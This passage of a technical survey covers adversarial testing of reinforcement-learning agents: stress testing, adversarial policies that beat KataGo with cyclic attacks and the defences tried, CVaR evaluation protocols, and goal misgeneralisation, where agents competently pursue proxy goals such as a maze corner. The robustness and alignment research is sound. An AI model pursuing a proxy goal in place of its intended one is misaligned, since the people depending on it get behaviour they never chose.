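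Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least if the search picks starting conditions in proportion to P(x)√f(x), where P is the usual distribution of starting conditions and f(x) is the true probability of failure from x. In practice they draw a starting condition from P, keep it with probability √f(x), and draw again if they reject it, using a learned estimate in place of the true f. This saves computation because they run the agent only from the conditions they keep.

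They then measured how many episodes each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time. In the driving task, the guided method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. The reduction is smaller than in failure search because a search can stop at the first failure, whereas a good estimate has to account for all the common kinds of failure.

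Better estimates also help a developer choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid, so it could not distinguish between those 36. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to pick.

### Adaptive stress testing

A learned predictor selects only how an episode starts. Adaptive stress testing also controls what happens during the episode, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor errors, to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

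The search is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. At each step, the searcher picks a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the system under test responds. The searcher's reward has three parts, which *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes for aircraft software:

- a fixed reward for causing a failure, usually set to zero;
- a penalty for ending without a failure, equal to how far the system was from failing, such as the closest distance between two aircraft;
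- a term that favours likely disturbances, usually the logarithm of their probability.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reflects how likely the whole sequence is. If one sensor error with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is enough to cause a crash, it scores higher than three independent errors of 1 in 20 each, whose combined probability is 1 in 8,000. The distance penalty guides the search before it has found any failure, whereas Uesato and colleagues used only whether the agent failed.

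*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The search found several categories of near collision, which the researchers reported to the ACAS X team. They also used a version of the method to look for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS, the older warning system. This resembles a search for regret with TCAS as the reference policy. The results supported the view that ACAS X would be considerably safer than TCAS and formed part of the case for certifying ACAS X.

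The computation needed depends on the search algorithm, since every candidate sequence requires a simulation. In tests on a self-driving car, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning used less computation than tree search and identified failures that were more likely to occur.

Even with the likelihood term, the search can return accidents that nobody could have avoided. The method also doesn't estimate the total probability of failure, because the most likely failure may be only one of many. A thousand other failures, each half as likely, would together add far more to that total.

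### Mapping the weaknesses of a football team

A search for the single worst level can keep returning variations of one mistake. Quality-diversity search instead fills a grid with different kinds of levels and keeps the best example of each kind. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to find weaknesses in TiZero, a program that controls a full team in a football simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and was the strongest program for that game.

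In their method, MADRID, a level consists of the starting positions of the ball and 20 outfield players. The grid has 160 cells for different ball positions, repeated for each of 51 reference policies. These are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in programs. The search works as follows:

1. Fill some of the cells with random levels.
2. Pick a stored level and its reference policy, and move the players and the ball slightly at random.
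3. Let the reference policy play against TiZero from the new positions, and let TiZero play against itself from the same positions.
4. Subtract TiZero's average result from the reference policy's. A goal scored counts as 1 and a goal conceded as −1.
5. Store the new level if its cell is empty or holds a level with a lower score, then return to step 2.

The score estimates regret, using the reference policy as PAIRED uses its antagonist. Each match lasts at most 128 steps and the researchers average four repetitions, so scoring one level takes up to 1,024 steps, compared with 3,000 for a single full game.

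On random levels, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average. But on about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a policy that was weaker overall outperformed TiZero, and on about 70% it scored against TiZero within the 128 steps. A version of the search that kept the grid but generated every new level from scratch did about as well at first and then fell behind, so editing stored levels helped.

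Many of the failures were easy to recognise. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when it could have moved to a better position, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker could walk past three of them and score.

Some of the high regret estimates may be due to luck. Suppose both policies would score a goal from a position half the time and never concede, so the true regret is zero. About once in 256 tests, the reference policy would score in all four of its attempts and TiZero in none of its four. A search that tests thousands of levels and keeps those with the highest estimates will collect some of these cases, and retesting the stored levels would remove many of them. Luck is a less convincing explanation for repeated mistakes such as the offside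 passes.

### Opponents trained to beat one agent

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the environment, so a developer can look for weaknesses by freezing an agent and training an opponent to beat it. Unlike the adversaries that disturb a robot during training, this opponent faces an agent that can't adapt.

In a 2020 paper, Adam Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues trained opponents to beat simulated humanoids that had learned contests such as sumo wrestling by playing against copies of themselves. The opponents trained for less than 3% as many steps as the humanoids, yet they won reliably. They did so by confusing the humanoids rather than by playing the game well, often with movements that looked random.

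As Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, those humanoids played below human level, so their failures might have come from limited skill. Go was a stricter test because the best Go programs were far stronger than any human. Its rules also provide the limit that the search needs, because the opponent can only make legal moves from the normal starting position. An agent that loses to a weak opponent has therefore made an avoidable mistake.

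### The cyclic attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to explore possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it explores, and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

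Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to its weights. It learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

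According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search, and 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move. It could still win when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs.

The attack also worked on other leading Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked program on a public Go server (*Human games*).

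### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding cyclic positions to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games started from hand-written positions of this kind, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original attacker.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the defended networks and tried two further defences. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some people suspected that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods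 of the board.

| Defending network | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, cyclic positions added | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
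| After nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same new cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploited a different mistake. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training the network it beat.

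After nine rounds, KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. It still lost 42% of games to the last attacker, which had trained against the final network. That attacker used 26% as much computation as the defended network. A separate attacker, which had never played the earlier networks, used less than 5% as much.

The nine rounds did provide some protection. The separate attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack on undefended KataGo remained effective with much more search. That is a useful improvement for a developer who can run the extra search at every move. But the defence needed a lot of computation, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them.

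The vision transformer's result shows that convolution alone does not explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how cyclic groups work.

Ju, Wu and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. Their mixed network lost 24% of games to the original cyclic attacker, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional one. The test used 720 games from 24 openings that already contained cyclic patterns. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, the test that the other defences failed.

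Recent reports suggest that the weakness is smaller but still there. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make such networks reliably robust. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that deliberately chaotic play can beat the best programs even when they have a nine-stone head start. He gave no measured win rate.

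The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game he concentrated on securing territory, so the match provides a different kind of evidence, mainly about how well KataGo plays against a strong conventional opponent.

### Does training on failures remove the weakness?

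In Go, training KataGo on its failures mostly taught it to handle the particular attacks it had practised against. New attackers usually found another cyclic attack, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human who understands the idea, but what KataGo learned from one version did not transfer reliably to the next.

Wu's explanation is that cyclic groups are rare in self-play and have a huge number of variations. The outcome can depend on the size of the ring, the empty points around each group, and fights with several other groups at once. Adding examples corrects most cases, but an attacker needs only one that remains. Training on many more kinds of attack might eventually cover the remaining cases, so Tseng and colleagues propose faster ways of finding attacks.

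*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker to fool a neural network that interprets error signals so that errors in quantum computers can be corrected, then retrained the network on the attacks. Successful attacks on the network's main weak spot fell from 36,610 to 1,339, while the network's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker, trained from scratch, then found a different weak spot that accounted for most of its successes.

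### Feeding driving failures back into training

Autonomous-driving researchers now often search for dangerous traffic scenarios and train agents on them. *Adv-BMT* (2025) generated collision scenarios from recorded traffic and added them to a driving agent's training set. The researchers tested the agent on 100 unmodified recordings and 100 scenarios with generated collisions. It was more robust in dangerous traffic than an agent trained only on the original recordings.

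The same generator produced the training scenarios and the dangerous test scenarios, using different recordings for each. What the agent learned therefore carried over to new scenes, but the result doesn't show how it would cope with a different kind of attack. A stronger test would train a new attacker against the finished agent, as researchers did in Go.

Newer studies pay more attention to whether the driver can learn from a failure. *CriticalScenes* (2026) generates vehicles on a collision course together with examples of how to avoid them. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) train their generator on pairs of scenarios to favour those that are dangerous but avoidable, then match the training scenarios to the driver's current ability. This turns failure search back into environment design, where difficulty must also be balanced against what the driver can learn.

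## Measuring worst-case performance

A failure search can show that a student has a weakness, but showing that one training method produces more robust students than another requires a test that is fair to both and measures more than average performance.

### What each test can show

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average return on random levels | Typical performance | Rare failures |
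| Hand-designed levels | Transfer to particular layouts that people find difficult | Weaknesses the designers did not think of |
| Minimum return over repeated attempts | How badly an attempt at a given level can go | Failures on levels outside the test |
| CVaR on random levels | Average success on the student's own worst levels | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
| Levels from a fresh adversary | Failures that a search can find in the finished student | Failures the search misses, and how common any failure is |

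In this setting, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average success rate on the α% of levels where the agent does worst. Suppose an agent always solves 99% of levels and never solves the rest. Its CVaR is 0% at α = 1%, 90% at α = 10% and 99% at α = 100%, which is the average over all levels. The average alone would make the agent look nearly perfect.

Worst-case performance can be measured by having a new adversary train or search against the finished student, which has had no chance to adapt to it. The Go program KataGo usually beat the attackers it had practised against but lost most of its games to a new one at a low search setting. A fair comparison of training methods requires using the same search algorithm and the same amount of computation against every student, because a longer search makes any student look worse.

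Gilewicz and colleagues add a test that is easy to interpret. They vary one feature of otherwise flat ground, such as step height, and find the largest value at which the robot still succeeds half the time. On a four-legged robot called W01-TEK, the best students could climb 5-centimetre steps, while students trained on random terrain managed 4 centimetres. A developer can use the test to see which feature to work on, but it cannot find failures that occur only when several features are combined.

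### Why small hand-made sets are weak evidence

Most studies of environment design test their student agents on about a dozen mazes drawn by people. If an agent fails on 1% of all levels, a random sample of twelve has only an 11% chance of including one of those failures. Hand-drawn mazes are harder than random ones, so they may reveal a failure more often, but how much more often is unknown. Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary and do not test the central claim of these methods, that they produce agents that are robust on the worst solvable levels.

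Reusing test layouts weakens the evidence. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings for their maze experiments by average return on three layouts, all of which were among the eight in their final test. Many later studies used the same layouts, so researchers may have kept developing certain methods partly because those methods happen to suit these layouts.

Structured levels are still worth testing, because performance on random levels doesn't predict performance on structured ones very well. On three of the five robots that Gilewicz and colleagues studied, the best method on random terrain was not the best on structured terrain. A structured test can also be large. Theirs had 1,792 levels, made up of seven types of terrain, four strengths of each type and 64 versions of each strength.

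### The CVaR protocol

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a test that samples many levels and then concentrates on the worst:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels that have a solution.
2. Run the student for ten episodes on each level and record its success rate.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the student on those levels again, and report the average success rate from this second run only.
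5. Do the same for every training run of the method, and report the mean and standard error.

The sample must include only solvable levels. If 2% of the levels were impossible, every method would have a CVaR of zero at α = 1%, and the test could not distinguish between the methods.

The second run is necessary because step 3 tends to select levels on which the student was unlucky. Suppose a student has a true success rate of exactly 90% on every level, so it has no weak spots. At α = 1%, the test selects 100 of the 10,000 levels. By chance, the student will succeed five times or fewer out of ten on about 16 levels and six times on about 112 more. Its average success rate on the worst 100 levels will therefore be about 58%. When the student plays those 100 levels again, the average returns to about 90%.

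Gilewicz and colleagues give a similar example with 2,000 levels, four episodes on each and a true success rate of 50% on every level. Using the same episodes to rank and score the levels makes the worst quarter appear to have a success rate of 19%. They get more from their data by running two passes, ranking the levels on the first and scoring them on the second, then swapping the passes and averaging the two results.

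The second run leaves an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the student's true success rate is 50% on 100 of the levels and 90% on the other 9,900, so the correct result at α = 1% is 50%. With only ten episodes per level in the first run, the student does well on some hard levels by luck, so they aren't selected, and about 34 of the 100 selected levels are easy ones. The second run then gives about 64%, which makes the student look safer than it is. Using a hundred episodes per level in the first run would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

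Sample size also limits which failures this evaluation can detect. If a kind of failure affects one level in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 levels has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample includes one such level, it is only one of the 100 that make up the result at α = 1%. The guided searches in the previous section are better for finding failures this rare. Rutherford and colleagues' evaluation ranks random levels and does not use an adversary to build new ones, although they call it adversarial.

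CVaR also doesn't show whether two methods fail on the same levels. The researchers therefore compare methods level by level, counting how many levels one method solves x% of the time and the other y% of the time. As a check, Gilewicz and colleagues calculate how large the differences would be by chance if the two policies were identical.

### Results in four environments

Rutherford and colleagues used the protocol to compare SFL, their learnability-based method, with random levels and the regret-based replay methods.

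| Environment | Training runs per method | What they kept equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | 10 | Computing time of SFL and ACCEL | Methods similar on average; SFL better on the worst levels |
| JaxNav, four robots | 5 | Student updates | SFL best; replay methods no better than random levels |
| Mazes | 10 | Student updates | Most methods similar on hand-designed mazes; SFL better on the worst levels |
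| XLand-Minigrid | 5 | Computing time of SFL and PLR | SFL better than both PLR and random levels, on the worst levels and on the standard test |

The results for one robot and for mazes show why average performance is a poor measure of worst-case performance. If a method scores 50 percentage points higher on the worst 1% of levels and the same on the rest, its average rises by only half a point, which can easily be hidden by variation between training runs.

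With one robot, extra computation does not explain SFL's advantage. A run took 46 minutes with SFL, 84 with robust PLR and 98 with the robust version of ACCEL, which also trains only on replayed levels. Extra tuning does not explain it either, since the researchers did 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL.

The comparison with four robots is less even because SFL took about 25 hours and ACCEL about 18 on the same type of graphics processor, so some of SFL's lead could come from the extra computing time. The main tests also used only 100 sampled maps and a hand-designed set, with between one and ten robots. The researchers checked that each robot had a route to its own goal, but this does not guarantee that all four can reach their goals without blocking each other.

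The replay methods' failure to beat random levels in that environment is harder to dismiss, although the settings may have favoured random levels. Rutherford and colleagues tuned PPO for random levels with one robot, then used those settings for every method. SFL still outperformed the other methods under these settings.

Worst-case results also depend on which levels the test samples. The researchers repeated the evaluation on 10,000 easier levels, with at most half as many obstacles. In JaxNav, SFL kept a clear lead. In the mazes, all the methods were very close, and the robust replay methods did slightly better at small values of α. A result for the worst 1% of levels is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also states how it sampled the levels.

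### Minimum returns in CarRacing

Jiang and colleagues had earlier measured bad outcomes when they tested robust PLR on Formula One circuits. They ran each trained student ten times on each circuit, took the lowest return, and averaged these minimums over ten training runs. Robust PLR had higher minimums than the other methods on many of the circuits, including the difficult Russian and American ones.

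The minimum return depends on consistency as well as skill. If two drivers both average 500 with normally distributed returns, the worst of ten attempts will average about 423 for a driver with a standard deviation of 50 and about 269 for one with a standard deviation of 150. The expected minimum also falls as the number of attempts rises, so minimums are comparable only between tests with the same number of attempts.

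The same study gives average returns for each circuit, which allow another check:

| Method | Average over 20 circuits | Average on its worst circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 341 | 115 |
| PAIRED | 19 | −119 |
| REPAIRED | 293 | 7 |
| PLR | 408 | 84 |
| Robust PLR | 534 | 228 |

Robust PLR leads both on average and on the worst circuit, so its gain was not confined to easy circuits. Ordinary PLR beats random tracks on average, but on the worst circuit the gap between them is within the margin of error. The figures cover only 20 fixed circuits, so they don't measure rare failures elsewhere in the level space.

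### How strong is plain randomisation?

A new method can look good because the method it is compared with is weak. Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024), in *JaxUED*, rewrote the standard methods in a fast software library and found that training on random mazes was competitive with the best of them. The table sets their average success rates beside those from two earlier libraries, on the same collection of test mazes:

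| Software | Random levels | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code released by Jiang and colleagues | 62% | 71% | 75% |
| A later library, called minimax | 55% | 70% | 73% |
| JaxUED | 69% | 66% | 72% |
| JaxUED, at most 25 walls | 54% | 46% | – |

In the older libraries, ACCEL scored 13 to 18 points higher than training on random levels. In JaxUED it scored only three points higher, despite playing more steps than the random-level method. That lead is not convincing, because the results come from ten training runs per method and the standard deviations in the third row are 5 to 9 points.

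Part of the reason may be how the code handled unfinished episodes. Replay methods play each level for a fixed number of steps and then switch to new ones. Doing the same with random levels cuts off any episode still in progress. Coward and colleagues let those episodes continue in the next round of training, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and describe cutting them off as potentially flawed.

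With a limit of 25 walls, Coward and colleagues report that random levels significantly outperformed every other method. This contradicts the earlier work more directly, because Jiang and colleagues had found robust PLR clearly ahead of random mazes with the same limit. But by a rough calculation from Coward and colleagues' averages, the lead over ordinary PLR, which scored 47%, was 7 points with a standard error of about 5. It is therefore safer to conclude that the advantage of replay disappeared than that random levels were better.

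Random levels do worse in environments where few of them are useful. In the Kinetix physics tasks, the student controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) report that most randomly generated Kinetix tasks are either trivial or unsolvable. They removed tasks that are solved when the student does nothing, but had no practical way to identify all the impossible ones. They trained students with SFL, which gives trivial and unsolvable tasks a score of zero, and tested them on 74 hand-designed tasks. The students solved most of the small tasks and fewer of the medium ones without having trained on them, and they improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones.

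Monette and colleagues, citing Kinetix, write that randomisation can compete in simple environments but falls behind in more complex ones. Randomisation does fall behind SFL, but Matthews and colleagues found in preliminary runs that PLR and ACCEL did not improve on random levels. The same was true in JaxNav with four robots. A better curriculum can improve on randomisation in a complex environment, but established methods don't necessarily do so.

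Kinetix also shows a practical limit of the CVaR protocol. When nobody can tell which levels are solvable, the worst 1% may be mostly impossible levels. A developer could keep only levels that at least one of several trained agents has solved, but this would exclude solvable levels that all of them fail, which may be the most important ones.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Monette and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the CVaR protocol, used it again in 2025 with ten training runs per method. In mazes, NCC with exact regret had its clearest lead on this test. In XLand-Minigrid and Craftax, the ranking on the worst levels roughly matched the ranking on the ordinary tests, so a tail measure does not always change the ranking. They left out single-robot JaxNav because its results were already close to the maximum.

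In the maze comparison, an NCC run took 62 minutes, compared with 28 for SFL, 43 for random levels and 45 for PLR, and NCC ran on a different graphics processor from the rest. NCC's lead may be real, but a developer with a fixed computing budget would need to see how SFL performs when trained for just as long.

Gilewicz and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, training each method five times on each robot. For each robot and set of levels, they identified a top group consisting of the best method and all those not significantly worse. Random terrain drawn from the full range was never in the top group in 20 comparisons. A curriculum common in robotics, which raises the difficulty when the robot succeeds and lowers it when the robot barely moves, was in it 13 times, and ACCEL was in it 11 times.

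Two simple changes to the random levels removed much of randomisation's disadvantage. The first reduced every terrain to a tenth of its full difficulty, and the second gave each terrain a random difficulty. On moderately difficult random terrain, the Unitree Go1 succeeded on 35% of levels after training on the full range, 62% after training on easy levels and 61% after training on mixed ones. Neither change needs a level buffer or a score. On structured terrain the two versions were less successful, and the easy version was never in the top group.

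The researchers also measured CVaR at α = 25%. On every robot except Boston Dynamics' Spot, every method in the top group on the hardest quarter of levels was also in the top group on average. Better averages on those robots therefore did not come at the expense of hard levels. However, the hardest quarter is a much milder tail than the worst 1%, and anything smaller would be difficult to measure with a few episodes per level.

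### A checklist for claims of robustness

These questions help in judging a report that a method makes agents more robust:

1. Is the baseline well tuned, and does it have the same level space? In the original PAIRED experiments, random mazes had up to 25 blocks, while PAIRED's generator could place 50. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50, PAIRED did worse than random mazes.
2. Did every method get equal compute? Equal student updates, equal simulation steps and equal time are different conditions. With equal updates, robust PLR plays about twice as many steps as random levels. With equal steps, it makes about half as many updates, and in JaxUED it finished in 1.0 hour instead of 1.5. A careful study reports all three figures.
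3. Are there enough training runs? With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, a difference has to reach about 6 points to be significant at the 5% level. More test episodes cannot replace more training runs. On W01-TEK, a PAIRED variant averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 26 points and counted as part of the top group, while a method that reliably reached 90% did not. The variant's results were simply too erratic to prove that it was worse than the best method, at 91%.
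4. Are the test levels solvable? If the researchers could not check, a low score in the tail may reflect impossible levels.
5. Are the levels unseen? They should be new to the student, and the researchers should not have used them to choose settings.
6. Does the study report a tail metric, with separate episodes for selecting the worst levels and for scoring them?
7. Has anyone attacked the finished student with a fresh search, using the same budget for each method?

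PACE scores a level by how far training on it moves the policy's weights. Yuan and colleagues compared it with random levels, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL, but not SFL. They trained ten students per method and tested them on 12 hand-designed mazes, random mazes of 51 × 51 cells, and 20 levels of Craftax. Every method got the same number of student updates in the mazes and the same number of simulation steps in Craftax. The tests were suitably different from training, and PACE's 72% success rate on the large mazes was well above the other methods' rates.

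Yuan and colleagues' headline measure, the interquartile mean, discards the lowest quarter of the results along with the highest, so it is close to the opposite of a tail metric. A method that always failed on three of the 12 mazes and always solved the other nine would score 100%. PACE scored 96.4%. They also report an average shortfall from perfect success of 17.2%, which implies an average success rate of about 83%, compared with about 70% for the best earlier method. In Craftax, PACE scored 0.69 and robust PLR 0.62, with confidence intervals that overlap heavily.

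The maze results are good evidence that PACE improves average transfer. The main experiments are much weaker evidence that it improves the worst case, because they include no measure of performance on the worst levels and no search for new failures.

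## Checking that the agent learned the intended goal

A low score on hard levels does not reveal why an agent fails there. The agent may lack the necessary skill, or it may be competently pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the first kind of failure benign and the second malign.

Goal misgeneralisation is a harmful failure in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Two groups, one led by Lauro Langosco and the other by Rohin Shah, demonstrated it in trained agents in 2022.

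Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to the same route in almost every maze, so the mouse gets almost the same reward for either. If it has learned to go to the corner and the cheese is somewhere else, it will navigate expertly to the corner and ignore the cheese. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, a goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in training but not elsewhere.

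### Levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether the choice of training objective can prevent goal misgeneralisation. They first divide levels by whether they separate the true goal, reaching the cheese, from the proxy goal, reaching the corner. If the cheese is in the corner, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, so training on that level cannot discourage a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can take the best route to the corner and still earn no reward.

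A level separates the intended goal from the proxy goal by C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best policy's true reward by more than C. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the goals, and let β be the larger share after deployment. The dangerous case is when α is near zero and β is near one.

### Two theorems

Both theorems allow for imperfect training, which finds a policy that scores within a small tolerance ε of the best possible.

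The theorem about average return assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy has an average return in training within ε of the best, but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and loses more than βC in true return there. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. In training, this policy loses nothing on levels that do not separate the goals and at most 1 on levels that do, so its average loss is at most α.

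The theorem about minimax regret supports the opposite conclusion. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its true return is within ε of the best on every distribution over levels, including the one it meets after deployment. The proof assumes that the student can see the complete level. One policy can then, in principle, act optimally on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on average over any distribution.

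Suppose α = 0.001, ε = 0.01, every maze is solvable, and reaching the cheese always earns 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner and stays there averages 0.999 in training, only 0.001 below the best possible score and well within the tolerance. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after deployment, the mouse's average drops to 0.1. Its worst-case regret is 1, a hundred times the tolerance, so it fails the minimax-regret criterion. Any policy that meets the minimax-regret tolerance averages at least 0.99 in deployment.

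Raising α above ε rules out this mouse, but a policy within ε of the best average can still lose up to ε/α on the separating levels. A mouse could stay within the tolerance while missing the cheese in half of those levels if α = 0.02, or in a tenth of them if α = 0.1.

The comparison somewhat favours minimax regret, because the same ε is much harder to reach under that objective. A student that fails completely on one level in a million can have a nearly perfect average, but its worst-case regret is still 1. The theorem also assumes an adversary that finds the student's worst levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding them.

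Partial observability also weakens the guarantee, because the smallest possible worst-case regret may no longer be zero. In the T-mazes described earlier, this minimum is 1 because the student has to guess which arm holds the goal. A student could then pursue a proxy goal in all the ordinary mazes and still satisfy minimax regret, since its regret in those mazes can be at most 0.9.

The theorem about average return also does not predict that training will produce the corner-seeking mouse. A cheese-seeking mouse scores at least as well, so the outcome depends partly on which goal the network learns more easily. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes both influences in its behavioural selection model. A pattern of thought becomes more likely if it leads to behaviour that causes training to select it, but the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was at the start.

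### Three grid worlds

The experiments used mazes of 13 × 13 cells in which the student sees the entire grid. Each world has one generator that produces mostly levels on which the goals agree and another that produces mostly separating levels:

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Goals mostly agree | Goals mostly separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random cell |
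| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish in one cell | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, so a wrong choice is final. The student's input contains six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the copies to encourage the student to follow the dish, which makes the failure clearer but less natural.

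They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as extra comparisons. Domain randomisation trained on the resulting mix as it was. Robust replay and ACCEL, the methods that store high-regret levels and, in ACCEL's case, edit them, drew new levels from the same mix. Each used two versions of regret:

- Sampled regret is the highest return any version of the student has achieved on the level, minus the current student's average return there.
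- Exact regret replaces that highest return with the best achievable one. For the cheese worlds, a program calculates it from the shortest path. For Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect the objects.

After training, every student played 256 levels from the separating generator. The researchers checked that low scores there came from the wrong goal and not from a lack of skill. The students did well on levels where the goals agreed, and on separating levels the proxy score rose as the true score fell, with the mouse still reaching the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, where no definition of the proxy goal is fully satisfactory, the researchers recorded how many keys the mouse carried. Carrying more than three keys is a sign of the wrong goal, because a separating level has only three chests to open.

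### How rare the separating levels could be

The smallest share of separating levels at which students learned the intended goal differed enormously between the weakest and strongest methods:

| Method | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |
| ACCEL with exact regret | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

ACCEL's figures are the smallest positive share in the experiment, so its real threshold may be lower. The other combinations mostly fell between these two. In Cheese in the Corner, all four regret-based versions learned the right goal at a 1% share, and some learned it at lower shares. Robust replay with sampled regret was generally the least reliable of the four.

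The improvement came with more training on separating levels. In nearly every case, the regret-based methods trained on these levels far more often than random sampling would have, although the share fell as α fell. The theorem guarantees protection at any α, but a buffer can keep only levels that sampling or editing has produced.

The methods trained for the same number of updates, but in the two cheese worlds a run took about 40 minutes with randomisation and 80 with the regret-based methods. The extra time alone probably does not explain such a large gap in robustness, because in Cheese on a Dish, training with randomisation for much longer made the agent only slightly more robust.

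The share of training levels that must be randomised also depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in a version of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must reach a coin.

A good average result can hide cases where the agent still follows the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze and the mouse's starting cell fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. With stronger methods and larger values of α, the mouse reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some students still failed in some of them. The test covers only one maze and one training run for each setting, but it takes little compute and shows a developer which cheese positions lead the agent to abandon the intended goal.

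### When sampled regret points the wrong way

ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than plain randomisation in Keys and Chests. A student can open at most three chests on either type of level, since each chest uses up a key. Even a poor student will sometimes open several by chance when the maze has ten chests, but it rarely does when there are only three, so the highest return on record for those levels stays far below what is possible.

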